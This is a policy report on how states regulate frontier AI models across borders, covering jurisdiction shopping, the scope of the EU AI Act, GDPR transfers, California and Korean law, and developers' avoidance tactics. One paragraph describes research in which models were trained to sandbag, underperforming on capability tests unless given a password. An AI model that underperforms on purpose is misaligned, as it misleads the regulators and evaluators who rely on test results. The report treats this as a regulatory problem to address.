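# Jurisdiction Shopping and Enforcement Gaps in the Cross-Border Governance of Advanced AI

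## Why rules for advanced AI stop at borders

Cross-border AI governance is the effort by states to regulate AI models that companies build in one country, run in another and sell in many more. It mainly concerns frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots and coding agents) at or near the limit of current capability. These models are hard for any government to regulate because the people, machines and records it needs to reach are often abroad. European data protection regulators have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s, and much of the evidence about what works comes from them.

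International law gives a state two ordinary grounds for regulating a company. It may govern what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do anywhere. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that both grounds can apply to the same data center. The country where it stands can claim authority over it, and the operator's home country may also have a "jurisdictional hook". A state can therefore usually find some ground for writing a rule, but enforcing it is harder because no state may send inspectors, search an office or seize a bank account in another country unless that country agrees.

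### One model, four countries

Suppose an AI developer incorporates in country A, trains its model in a rented data center in country B, keeps the finished model on servers in country C, and sells subscriptions in country D. Country D then passes a law requiring anyone who sells a frontier model there to test it for dangerous abilities before sale and report serious incidents afterwards.

D's regulator hears a rumor that the developer skipped the tests. The training logs are in B, the engineers who would know work in A, and the server records are in C. The only witnesses in D are customers, who know nothing about the testing. Even if a whistleblower supplied proof and the regulator fined the company, it would struggle to collect because the company has no office, staff or money in D. An enforcement gap is this difference between what a law requires and what an authority can detect, prove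 and penalize.

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to incorporate, train, host or launch in order to face weaker rules or a weaker regulator. A developer that operates in four countries because of cheap electricity and good engineers is not jurisdiction shopping, but D's regulator faces the same obstacles. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares the practice to merchants who escaped a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He expects developers who find safety audits too burdensome to move their work, though he names none that has. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI also warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with little oversight. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it would bear the cost of the rules, and the paper disputes the underlying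 belief that safety oversight badly slows developers.

A real case from 2026 has most of the same elements. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused it of training on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. He also accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's. Nvidia's boss disagreed with the White House account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If Kratsios is right, A is China and B is Thailand, but the complaint came from the United States, which had a stake because the chips were American.

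Renting such chips from abroad was mostly lawful at the time. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on Chinese firms' use of Southeast Asian data centers, explains that this was because US export regulations applied to physical goods. A data center in the region could legally buy the chips and keep them on site while a Chinese customer used them over the internet. The customer risked a penalty if it was on a US blacklist, hid behind a shell company or smuggled the chips home. People in the data center business told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese firms had settled on training models abroad and running them at home.

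In November 2026 the US government closed much of that gap by basing license requirements on who uses a chip, not only on where it is. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), a data center anywhere in the world now needs a US license to serve a firm headquartered in China, and the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

### What can move, and how fast

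A model's life has roughly six stages: data, training, weights, hosting, access and use. Some are much easier than others for a developer to move to another country.

Training data are mostly text, images and code, much of it from the public web. A developer can assemble the same collection in any country with a good internet connection, but whether that is lawful depends on the country. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives a difficult example. If a developer trained a model on the personal data of EU residents, the training likely violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). How should an EU regulator treat someone else who fine-tunes that model (trains it a little further) for a local purpose and never touches the original data?

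Training depends on location more than any other technical stage because it takes large numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that only a few countries have the computing infrastructure, energy and talent to do it at the frontier. New sites take years to build. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data center capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to a count cited by 华尔街见闻. But developers can rent capacity and drop a lease quickly. In the week the US government announced its November rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is evidence that a developer can leave a site quickly, though a Chinese firm under the new rule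 would probably find it harder to secure another.

Training produces files of model weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 37 minutes. A model that took months to train in country B can therefore be in country C within an hour.

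A developer can reverse a transfer of model weights between its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, spread "quickly and irreversibly", in the words of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), often through many rounds of modification in several jurisdictions. People have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer has no central point from which to monitor what happens after release. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a derivative back to its source, but these signals are harder to sustain once other people control the files, and tracing a model does not recover it.

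Hosting a model means keeping its weights on servers that answer users' requests, and choosing where those servers are is nearly as simple as changing a setting. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, rates region-locked processing as deployable today. Amazon and Google let cloud customers choose a region, and Anthropic offers a setting whose current values are "us" and "global". A regulator could order a developer to use such controls, but the developer could also use them to pick the host country it prefers.

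When a developer keeps a model's weights, customers buy access, which is the right to send requests and get answers. The developer can open access in a new country overnight and close it just as quickly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release, including monitoring usage, limiting request rates, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy.

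The use of a model rarely moves from one jurisdiction to another. A hospital in D that relies on the model stays in D, as do its patients. This makes rules that apply to the sale or the user attractive to lawmakers, because a developer cannot relocate its customers in D, only give them up.

### The binding rules in December 2026

Much of what developers do about frontier risks remains voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal requirements.

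The European Union has the most developed set. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, and the guidelines that European Commission's *General FAQ* describes give a working test: training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the model can generate language, images or video. The Act calls the developer a provider. European Commission's *Article 53*, the text as amended to July 2026, gives providers four main duties:

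- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the Act themselves;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is classified as having "systemic risk." Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the working threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that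 line. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, and *Article 55* also requires them to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Several of these duties concern stages that may have taken place far from Europe. A provider that trained its model in Texas must account for that training to the AI Office, the European Commission department in Brussels that supervises these providers, and must secure servers that EU inspectors cannot enter. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission says the office will first use technical dialogue with the provider, holding fines and orders to withdraw a model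 in reserve. How well that dialogue works depends on what a foreign developer chooses to disclose.

In the United States, rules written for frontier developers come mainly from states such as California, and federal preemption of those rules is in dispute. The federal government's strictest controls apply to chips. China regulates generative AI services offered to the public on its mainland and requires many providers to register with the authorities. Most other governments rely on guidance and company pledges, with exceptions such as South Korea.

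### The precedent: personal data leaving the EU

EU law has restricted the export of personal data (information about an identifiable person) since 1995. The restriction is now in Chapter V of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, sets out the order of steps for exporting data in *International data transfers*, a guide for small firms.

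An exporter first checks whether the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination's protection of personal data is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. If it has, data can flow as they would inside the EU. A decision can cover a whole country, as Switzerland's does, or only part of its economy. The American one covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

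Without such a decision, the exporter needs safeguards. Most firms use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved in advance and which bind the foreign recipient. A multinational group can instead adopt binding corporate rules for its own companies. Since the second Schrems judgment, the exporter must also check whether law or practice in the destination country would prevent the recipient from honoring the contract.

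The remaining options are narrow exceptions, including the person's explicit consent, the performance of a contract with that person, and legal claims. The EDPB treats these as a last resort that must not become routine.

How a law defines a transfer matters as much as the list. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023), a transfer requires an exporter subject to the GDPR, a disclosure of the data to another organization, and a recipient in a third country. Remote access is enough, so an exporter makes a transfer if a support technician abroad sees the data on a screen. Until November 2026, US chip law did not treat remote access as a transfer, and Chinese firms trained models on chips they accessed remotely.

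Personal data are a closer precedent for frontier models than copyright or arms control. Personal data and frontier models are both digital and valuable, strictly regulated on one side of a border and loosely on the other, and no worldwide treaty settles the conflict. Copyright also concerns things that anyone can copy, but nearly every state belongs to the same treaty on it. Arms control has strict export rules, but they mostly cover physical objects. Frontier models take several forms, and the comparison with personal data fits some better than others.

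| | Can someone copy it? | Can an authority see it cross a border? | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal data** | Yes, exactly and almost for free | Rarely; it depends on the exporter's records | Only if the recipient deletes every copy, which is hard to verify |
| **Model weights** | Yes, and each full copy is a working model | Rarely; the transfer looks like any other large file | Not after publication or theft |
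| **Access to a hosted model** | No, though a rival can train on the answers | The host sees each request; an authority sees what the host discloses | Yes, the host can cut it off at once |
| **Chips** | No | Often, at customs; remote use crosses unseen | Yes, if they are where an authority can seize them |

Model weights most resemble personal data, but a leak of weights is worse in one respect because it gives the new holder all of the model's capabilities, whereas a leaked customer file harms the people in it.

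The comparison is limited because Chapter V of the GDPR governs data leaving Europe, whereas frontier models mostly come in from outside. A data transfer by definition has an exporter whom the GDPR already binds and whom a regulator can hold responsible, but a model's developer may have nobody in Europe. A closer parallel is a case outside the transfer rules. In an example from the EDPB guidelines, Maria, who lives in Italy, orders a dress from a foreign website that targets EU customers but has no presence in the EU. Because she hands over her own data, there is no exporter and no transfer. The GDPR still applies to the shop because it targets people in the EU, but the regulator has to reach a company abroad directly, with no one in Europe to hold to a contract. The regulator is in much the same position when a European types a question into a chatbot on foreign servers.

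## Deciding which developers and models a law covers

A regulator can act against a foreign developer only if the law covers that developer. Lawmakers set a law's coverage by choosing triggers, the facts that bring a company or model under it. There are seven possible triggers: where the company is incorporated, where it has an office, where the model was trained, how much computing power was used, where the model is sold or released, where its output is used, and where harm occurs. Most statutes combine two or three.

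### What each trigger catches

Incorporation is the simplest trigger for coverage. Every state keeps a register of its own companies and can regulate them wherever they work. But this trigger excludes all foreign developers, and a domestic developer can avoid it by transferring ownership of the model to a new parent company abroad.

An office is harder for foreign developers to give up, because it helps them hire engineers and win large customers. It also gives the regulator people to question and assets to seize. But a developer that sells only over the internet may never need one.

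A law that applies where a model is trained can take effect before anyone misuses the model, and large data centers are hard to hide from local authorities. But it does not cover models trained abroad, which for most countries means every frontier model, and a developer can avoid it by renting chips elsewhere. Outsiders may also struggle to prove where training happened. Getty Images dropped part of its 2025 London case against Stability AI for lack of evidence that any training took place in Britain. A company that processes data on distant servers may still face a lawsuit under local law, however. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law in which Google argued that its processing took place on remote machines. The court let the case go ahead because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

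A computing-power threshold identifies models large enough to worry about but does not connect them to any country, so lawmakers usually pair it with another trigger. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, lawmakers like these thresholds because computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for the harms that different uses can cause. A threshold can miss a smaller model trained on a stronger model's answers. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold, and usually no one else has the records to check how much computing power it used.

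A law that applies to any model sold or released in a country covers every developer that wants customers there, though a developer can try to avoid it by supplying those customers through someone else. The law does not cover models that nobody sells or releases.

A law can reach further by covering use of a model's output. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt pays a foreign firm to score loan applications, and the firm runs the model on its own servers. Nobody has sold a model in Germany, but the bank uses the scores there. Yew and colleagues suggest that such a law could be avoided if a person outside the EU read the output and sent the bank a decision of their own. The bank would then formally receive a human judgment, even if the person simply copied the model's output.

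Finally, a law could cover any model that contributes to harm within the country. American courts have long applied antitrust law to foreign cartels that raise prices in the United States. A similar rule for AI would cover a model that nobody offered in the country, such as one that criminals abroad used to attack its hospitals. This trigger is the hardest to escape because a developer cannot choose where harm will occur. But it cannot be used to require tests before release, because the law applies only after the damage, and the authority must then show which model contributed to it.

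### From equipment to targeting in data protection law

Europe's data protection law originally had two main tests for which companies it covered, and later replaced one of them. Under the 1995 directive, a country's law applied to a company that processed personal data in the context of an establishment there (a stable presence such as a branch or subsidiary). It also applied to a company from outside the EU that used equipment in the country to process personal data.

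The equipment test gave strange results once commerce moved to the web. In 2002 the national regulators took the view that a website used a visitor's computer as its equipment if it stored a cookie (a small tracking file) there. A foreign firm that rented a server in Europe to process data about Brazilians could fall under the directive, while one that served thousands of Europeans without using any machine in Europe could stay outside it.

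Meanwhile the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, broadened the establishment test. Google ran its search engine from the United States, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. In 2014 the court held that the directive covered the search engine because the advertising funded it and the two were inseparable.

Article 3 of the GDPR keeps establishment as a trigger, regardless of where processing takes place, and replaces the equipment trigger with targeting. A company with no presence in the EU falls under the regulation if it offers goods or services to people there, paid or free, or monitors their behavior there. A website that is merely accessible to Europeans does not count as an offer, but prices in euros or a mention of customers in the EU can be evidence of one, which is why the GDPR covers the foreign shop that sold Maria her dress.

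This test would work well for a hosted chatbot, whose developer decides which countries people can sign up from. It works badly for published model weights, because a developer that uploads a file for the whole world is not addressing Europeans in particular and does not monitor anyone. The AI Act uses a broader test, which comes from product safety law.

### The scope of the AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the provision on scope as amended in 2026, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

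The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) read this broadly. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's account, lists the Commission's examples, which include an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model), a web page, an app store, a cloud service, a physical copy and an upload to a public repository. On this reading, access for a single European business or a download page open to everyone would seem to be enough. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to them.

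A model can also enter the market through another company's product. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer releases a model only outside the EU and another firm later builds it into a system for sale in the EU, the model counts as placed on the market and the original developer is its provider. But if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the firm that built the system becomes the provider instead. A license exclusion can therefore move the provider's duties from the company that trained the model to a firm that took no part in training it. The AI Office can easily find that firm, but the firm has no training records to hand over.

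Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the Union use the output of their AI system, meaning a working product built from a model and other components. The clause does not mention models. The Frankfurt bank's foreign supplier may therefore have duties for its loan-scoring system, but the bank's use of the scores does not by itself create duties for the developer of the underlying model.

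The Act has two research exemptions. The first covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The second covers models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues point out that the second exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could label its work as scientific research to qualify. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read it more strictly and think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

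The exemption for work before release also covers less than it appears to for a developer that intends to sell. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies throughout the model's life, including development, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 operations. In practice, part of the training falls under the Act if the developer plans to sell in Europe, while a developer with no such plan can train the same model without being subject to it.

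The Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they fall into its high-risk, prohibited or transparency categories. Open-source models get only the partial exemption from the documentation duties, which also frees foreign developers from the duty to appoint a representative. Bird & Bird note that a developer loses this exemption if it makes money from the model, including by charging for essential technical support or offering the model on a platform that carries advertising. The exemption does little for frontier developers, since almost every frontier model trained today is large enough for the Act to presume a systemic risk.

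The Act's boldest territorial claim is in the European Commission's *Recital 106*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles. It applies a provider's duty to have a copyright policy wherever the copying for training took place. Its stated purpose is to prevent any provider from gaining an advantage in the Union market through lower copyright standards elsewhere, so it is a rule against jurisdiction shopping. Its defenders treat it as a condition of entering the market, like a safety standard for imported toys.

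The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais argues in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a 2024 Wolters Kluwer blog post, that a recital can explain a duty but cannot create one, and that copyright is territorial. If a developer copies books on servers in Texas, American law governs the copying, even if the developer sells the finished model in Paris. It would be odd to fine a provider for failing to respect EU copyright law if it had not broken that law. Quintais accepts that EU law applies if the developer's web scraping has a clear connection to EU territory. He also notes that many developers use datasets compiled by outside groups such as Common Crawl, which the Act's model rules do not cover. He prefers a voluntary approach, in which developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to apply its copyright standards wherever they train.

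His argument seems strong against a fine for copying done abroad. It is weaker against an order to produce the policy, since Article 53 imposes that duty on every provider on the market.

### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a model using more than 10^26 operations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

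The definition does not mention California, so as written the law covers a developer in Seoul or Paris. A California court would still need some connection between the company and the state before it could hear a case. Kwon and Casper report that New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, explicitly covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers AI activity abroad that affects users or markets in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Safety duties for "high-performance" AI begin at 10^26 operations and include a risk management plan and reports to the science ministry. Below that threshold, a developer may still have to label generative AI. The act regulates those who supply AI and excludes those who only receive it, according to the Korean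 law firm Shin & Kim. A developer abroad could try to avoid the act by blocking Korean users, but the phrase "affects the market" is vague and could cover a model that reaches Koreans through another company's product.

### Models used only inside a company

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. According to Matteo Pistillo of the safety lab Apollo Research, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and the testing organization METR estimated in 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Companies commonly run internal models with fewer safeguards and give them access to code and computing clusters.

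*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) acknowledges that it is an open question whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally. On a plain reading it does not, because duties for models begin when a provider places one on the market. The contrary argument relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union." The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption.

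The Act therefore probably covers a developer whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased frontier model. It probably does not cover a developer whose engineers all work in San Francisco, since that developer does not use the model in the Union. Pistillo describes a possible exception in which the San Francisco staff send the system's research results to European colleagues, who use them. That argument relies on the output clause, which covers only systems.

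SB 53 covers internal use directly. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks from it and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" within the company, a term the law does not define. These duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a company funded by investors that sells nothing is exempt, however large its model.

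Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem with internal models. To show that a law covers one, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it and what the company does with it, but the regulator usually has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Regulators can learn about a model on sale from customers and the press, but they may learn about an internal one only through a whistleblower or an accident.

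### One model under four laws

Marram, an invented developer, is incorporated and has its only office in country A, and it trains its model in country B. Neither country has a law on frontier models. Training took 4 × 10^25 operations, and the training data include web pages about Europeans. The locations of Marram's incorporation, office and training do not bring it under any of the four laws. The computation used is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the Californian and Korean thresholds. The remaining questions of coverage depend on how Marram releases the model.

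| | Sold openly online | Offered to 200 selected partners | Used only by staff in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act (model rules)** | Applies, including the systemic-risk duties | Applies if any partner is in the EU, or builds the model into a product for sale there | Does not apply |
| **GDPR** | Applies if Marram offers the service to people in the EU | Binds partners in the EU, who must put Marram under contract if it processes personal data for them | Doubtful; a regulator would have to argue that training amounts to monitoring |
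| **SB 53** | Does not apply; the model is too small | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| **Korean AI Basic Act** | Applies if it affects Korean users, without the high-performance duties | Applies if it affects Korean users or markets | No evident effect in South Korea |

Developers do release models in the way the middle column describes. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The AI Act's definition of making available does not require an offer to the public, so a single partner in Lyon would be enough to bring Marram under the Act's model rules. If all 200 partners are outside the EU and Marram's license excludes European use, those rules do not bind Marram. If a partner later sells a product built on the model in Europe, the partner takes on the duties instead.

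No law clearly applies in the last column. Nobody outside Marram has to be told that the model exists, although it is four times the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

If Marram trains a successor model with 2 × 10^26 operations and again keeps it inside the company, it becomes a frontier developer under the wording of SB 53. But Marram has no office, customers or servers in California, so the state's courts probably could not hear a case against it.

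### Whether a law should claim more than a regulator can enforce

Marram's successor illustrates an objection that critics raised against data protection law long before frontier AI. In testimony in 1998, as the EU's directive took effect, Robert Litan doubted that any agency could "discipline operators of sites who move their servers off-shore" (quoted by Yew and colleagues). An unenforceable rule favors careless companies, which ignore it while careful ones pay to comply. It may also lead people to think that models are being checked when nobody can inspect them.

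Litan was partly wrong about the web. The American platforms that mattered most to European regulators opened subsidiaries in Europe because their customers and advertisers were there, and moving a server did not remove those subsidiaries. He was closer to right about companies with no presence in Europe.

Supporters of wide scope reply that a state can enforce a market trigger largely at home. It can order a model off its own market without searching an office in country A, and it can put pressure on the local cloud platforms, app stores and business customers that supply or use the model. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU. The stated purpose, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, is "to enable enforcement." A narrower law would leave local developers paying for tests that their foreign competitors could skip.

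The threat of losing a country's market can persuade a developer that earns money there to comply. It has much less force when anyone can download the model's weights from a foreign site, and none when the model never leaves the company. In those cases a regulator first needs to know that the model exists. New York's registration rule helps a little. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. If a developer sells a frontier model there without filing, the state can prove the violation with a receipt and its own register, and needs no training logs from abroad.

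## Identifying the ways a developer can avoid a law

Marram stayed outside most of four laws without breaking any of them, by making choices that real developers make for ordinary reasons, such as where to rent chips and which customers to serve first. Regulators also have to expect some developers to make the same choices in order to avoid the law. Yew and colleagues tried to predict how those developers would respond to the AI Act.

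### A taxonomy of avoidance

The paper uses the term "avoision", which legal scholars coined for conduct between avoidance and evasion, where a company keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. It lists a tactic only if the tactic complies with the Act's wording, runs against its intent and brings the company some benefit, such as lower compliance costs. It sorts the tactics by the part of the Act that each one exploits.

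| Part of the Act | What the company gains | Tactics | Older parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The Act does not apply at all | Put a person or a simple rule-based program between the AI and the user; run the AI abroad and send only the final result to the EU | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers created mutations with radiation and chemicals instead |
| **Exemptions** | Some or all duties fall away | Label commercial work as research; publish a model under a license that is open in name only | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a "scientific research" exemption |
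| **Categories** | Lighter duties | Report benchmarks on which the model looks weak; distill a large model into one below the computing threshold; pass the provider's role to another firm | Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |

A company could have an AI model label a large archive in advance, let customers search it by keyword, and then argue that the customers are using a search engine, not an AI system. It could also market a tutoring product, which would probably fall under the strict rules for high-risk systems in education, as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching.

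Yew and colleagues made the list by reading the Act and asking how a company trying to cut costs would respond to it. They found little evidence of companies using these tactics in 2025, which is why many of their examples involve crops, whales and cars. They also warn that no court had interpreted the Act, so some of the tactics might fail. The list is best read as a set of weak points in the text. Most of the tactics involve redesigning a product or its paperwork, while the better documented cases involve bigger decisions about where to launch, train or incorporate.

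### Lawful structuring and evasion

A developer can lawfully avoid a law by changing the facts to which it applies, but hiding those facts is evasion. For example, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations is lawfully below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but one that uses 2 × 10^25 and reports 9 × 10^24 is evading the law. Chinese firms that rented Nvidia chips abroad before November 2026 were mostly acting lawfully, while those that smuggled chips into China were not.

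"Sandbagging", or making a model underperform on a test, is harder to classify. Researchers have trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude to do badly on a benchmark unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues count this as avoision and compare it to Volkswagen's defeat devices, which reduced a car's emissions during tests, but Volkswagen broke the law. Sandbagging also looks like evasion, because a developer that trained a model to fail a capability test and sent the Commission the score as a true measure would be supplying misleading information, for which the Act allows fines. Choosing weak benchmarks from a public list is closer to avoision, at least until the Commission asks for the other results.

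The right response depends on whether a developer is evading the law or lawfully structuring its activities to avoid it. A regulator should investigate evasion, but lawful structuring requires a better rule or a court willing to look past the form of an arrangement.

### Delaying or withholding a launch

A developer can avoid a rule that applies to products offered in a market by not offering its product there. It can block sign-ups from the region or leave the region off its list of launch countries.

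A developer can avoid a law by withholding its product from the places where the law applies, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. The Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check for new users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Google left out the EU when it released its Bard chatbot in some 180 countries in May 2023. The Irish regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Bard reached the EU that July. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU customers, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The features arrived on European iPhones the following spring.

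A withheld launch probably does not count as avoision under the test that Yew and colleagues set. A law that requires safeguards before sale is working as intended when a product without them stays off the market. The delay was part of a negotiation, and OpenAI and Google both came back with changes or information that the regulators had asked for.

Withholding a product from a country costs the developer revenue and gives rivals time to sign up its customers. A small country, where less revenue is at stake, can therefore expect longer delays than the EU as a whole. Regulators can easily notice when a product is withheld, because developers publish the countries they serve. It is harder to detect a developer that officially withholds a product but still supplies it through resellers or customers who disguise their location. Signs of this would include payments from local bank cards and support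 in the local language. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers make clear that the Act still covers a company that deliberately ignores such use.

### Excluding a region by license

A developer can block a region from using a hosted model, but not from using weights it has published. It can instead exclude the region in the weights' license.

In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, under terms that withhold the rights to the multimodal versions (those that process images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The text-only versions do not have this restriction. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, which excluded developers based in the EU from the whole family because all of its models are multimodal.

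Meta had given its reason in July 2024, when it told the news site Axios that the European regulatory environment was too unpredictable. According to Axios, Meta's concern was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is nearly identical. That suggests Meta was more worried about how EU regulators would apply the law than about its text.

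Meta's license clause excludes European licensees but expressly allows Europeans to use products that others build with the models. As the Commission reads the AI Act, a developer that clearly excludes the EU can leave the provider's duties to whichever firm brings the model there. A regulator could reasonably argue that Meta has not clearly excluded the EU, and that it remains the provider when an American firm sells a Llama-based product in Paris.

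A license clause that excludes European users is easy to write. The developer loses some adoption among European programmers, but Europeans can still get the files from other sites, so the clause mainly restrains companies with lawyers. The clause is public, so regulators can read it, but it is more useful to know whether the developer has ever enforced it. Download records from the sites that host the weights would help to answer that.

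### Training where the law is weaker

*Getty Images v Stability AI* shows that a copyright claim can depend on where a model was trained. Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued it in the High Court but dropped its claim about training in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which is narrower and covers dealing in infringing goods, such as importing pirated DVDs that someone else made.

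In her judgment on that claim on November 4, 2025, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under the statute can be intangible, so a file of model weights could be one (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). She also held that Stability had imported the model by offering the weights for download in the UK, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. But Getty lost because she found that the weights change during training and do not store the images, so the model was not an infringing copy. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her view that Getty might have a case "in the jurisdiction where the Model was in fact trained".

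Stability AI probably trained Stable Diffusion in the United States. An early model card, the fact sheet published with the model, gave its computing region as "US-east". Large cloud companies keep many of their chips in that region, and nothing suggests that Stability trained there to escape British copyright law. But another developer could now train abroad for that purpose and rely on a High Court judgment.

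The technology law blog TechnoLlama notes that British law protects copyright owners better on paper than many other countries' laws do, because it has a much weaker exception for text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis. But this strictness keeps AI training out of Britain, and so out of reach of British copyright claims. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks the ruling could discourage developers from training in the UK.

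Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Mills & Reeve expect it to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that the model contains no copies. Even a win might do little for Getty. Taylor Wessing (2026) note that only the downloadable version enters the UK. The web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably stop offering the download and keep its British users.

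A developer that trains abroad is subject to the law of the country it chooses. Getty also sued Stability in the United States, where Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Regulators can look for signs of training abroad in cloud contracts, the region listed on a model card, and engineers working in a country where the developer has no matching computing bill. Getty did not have enough of this evidence in its British case against Stability.

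### Moving the company

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as coding and market research. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) notes that Manus runs on large language models built by Western companies. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, is therefore not a frontier developer, but it is the best-documented case of an AI company changing countries to escape its home government's rules and another government's suspicion.

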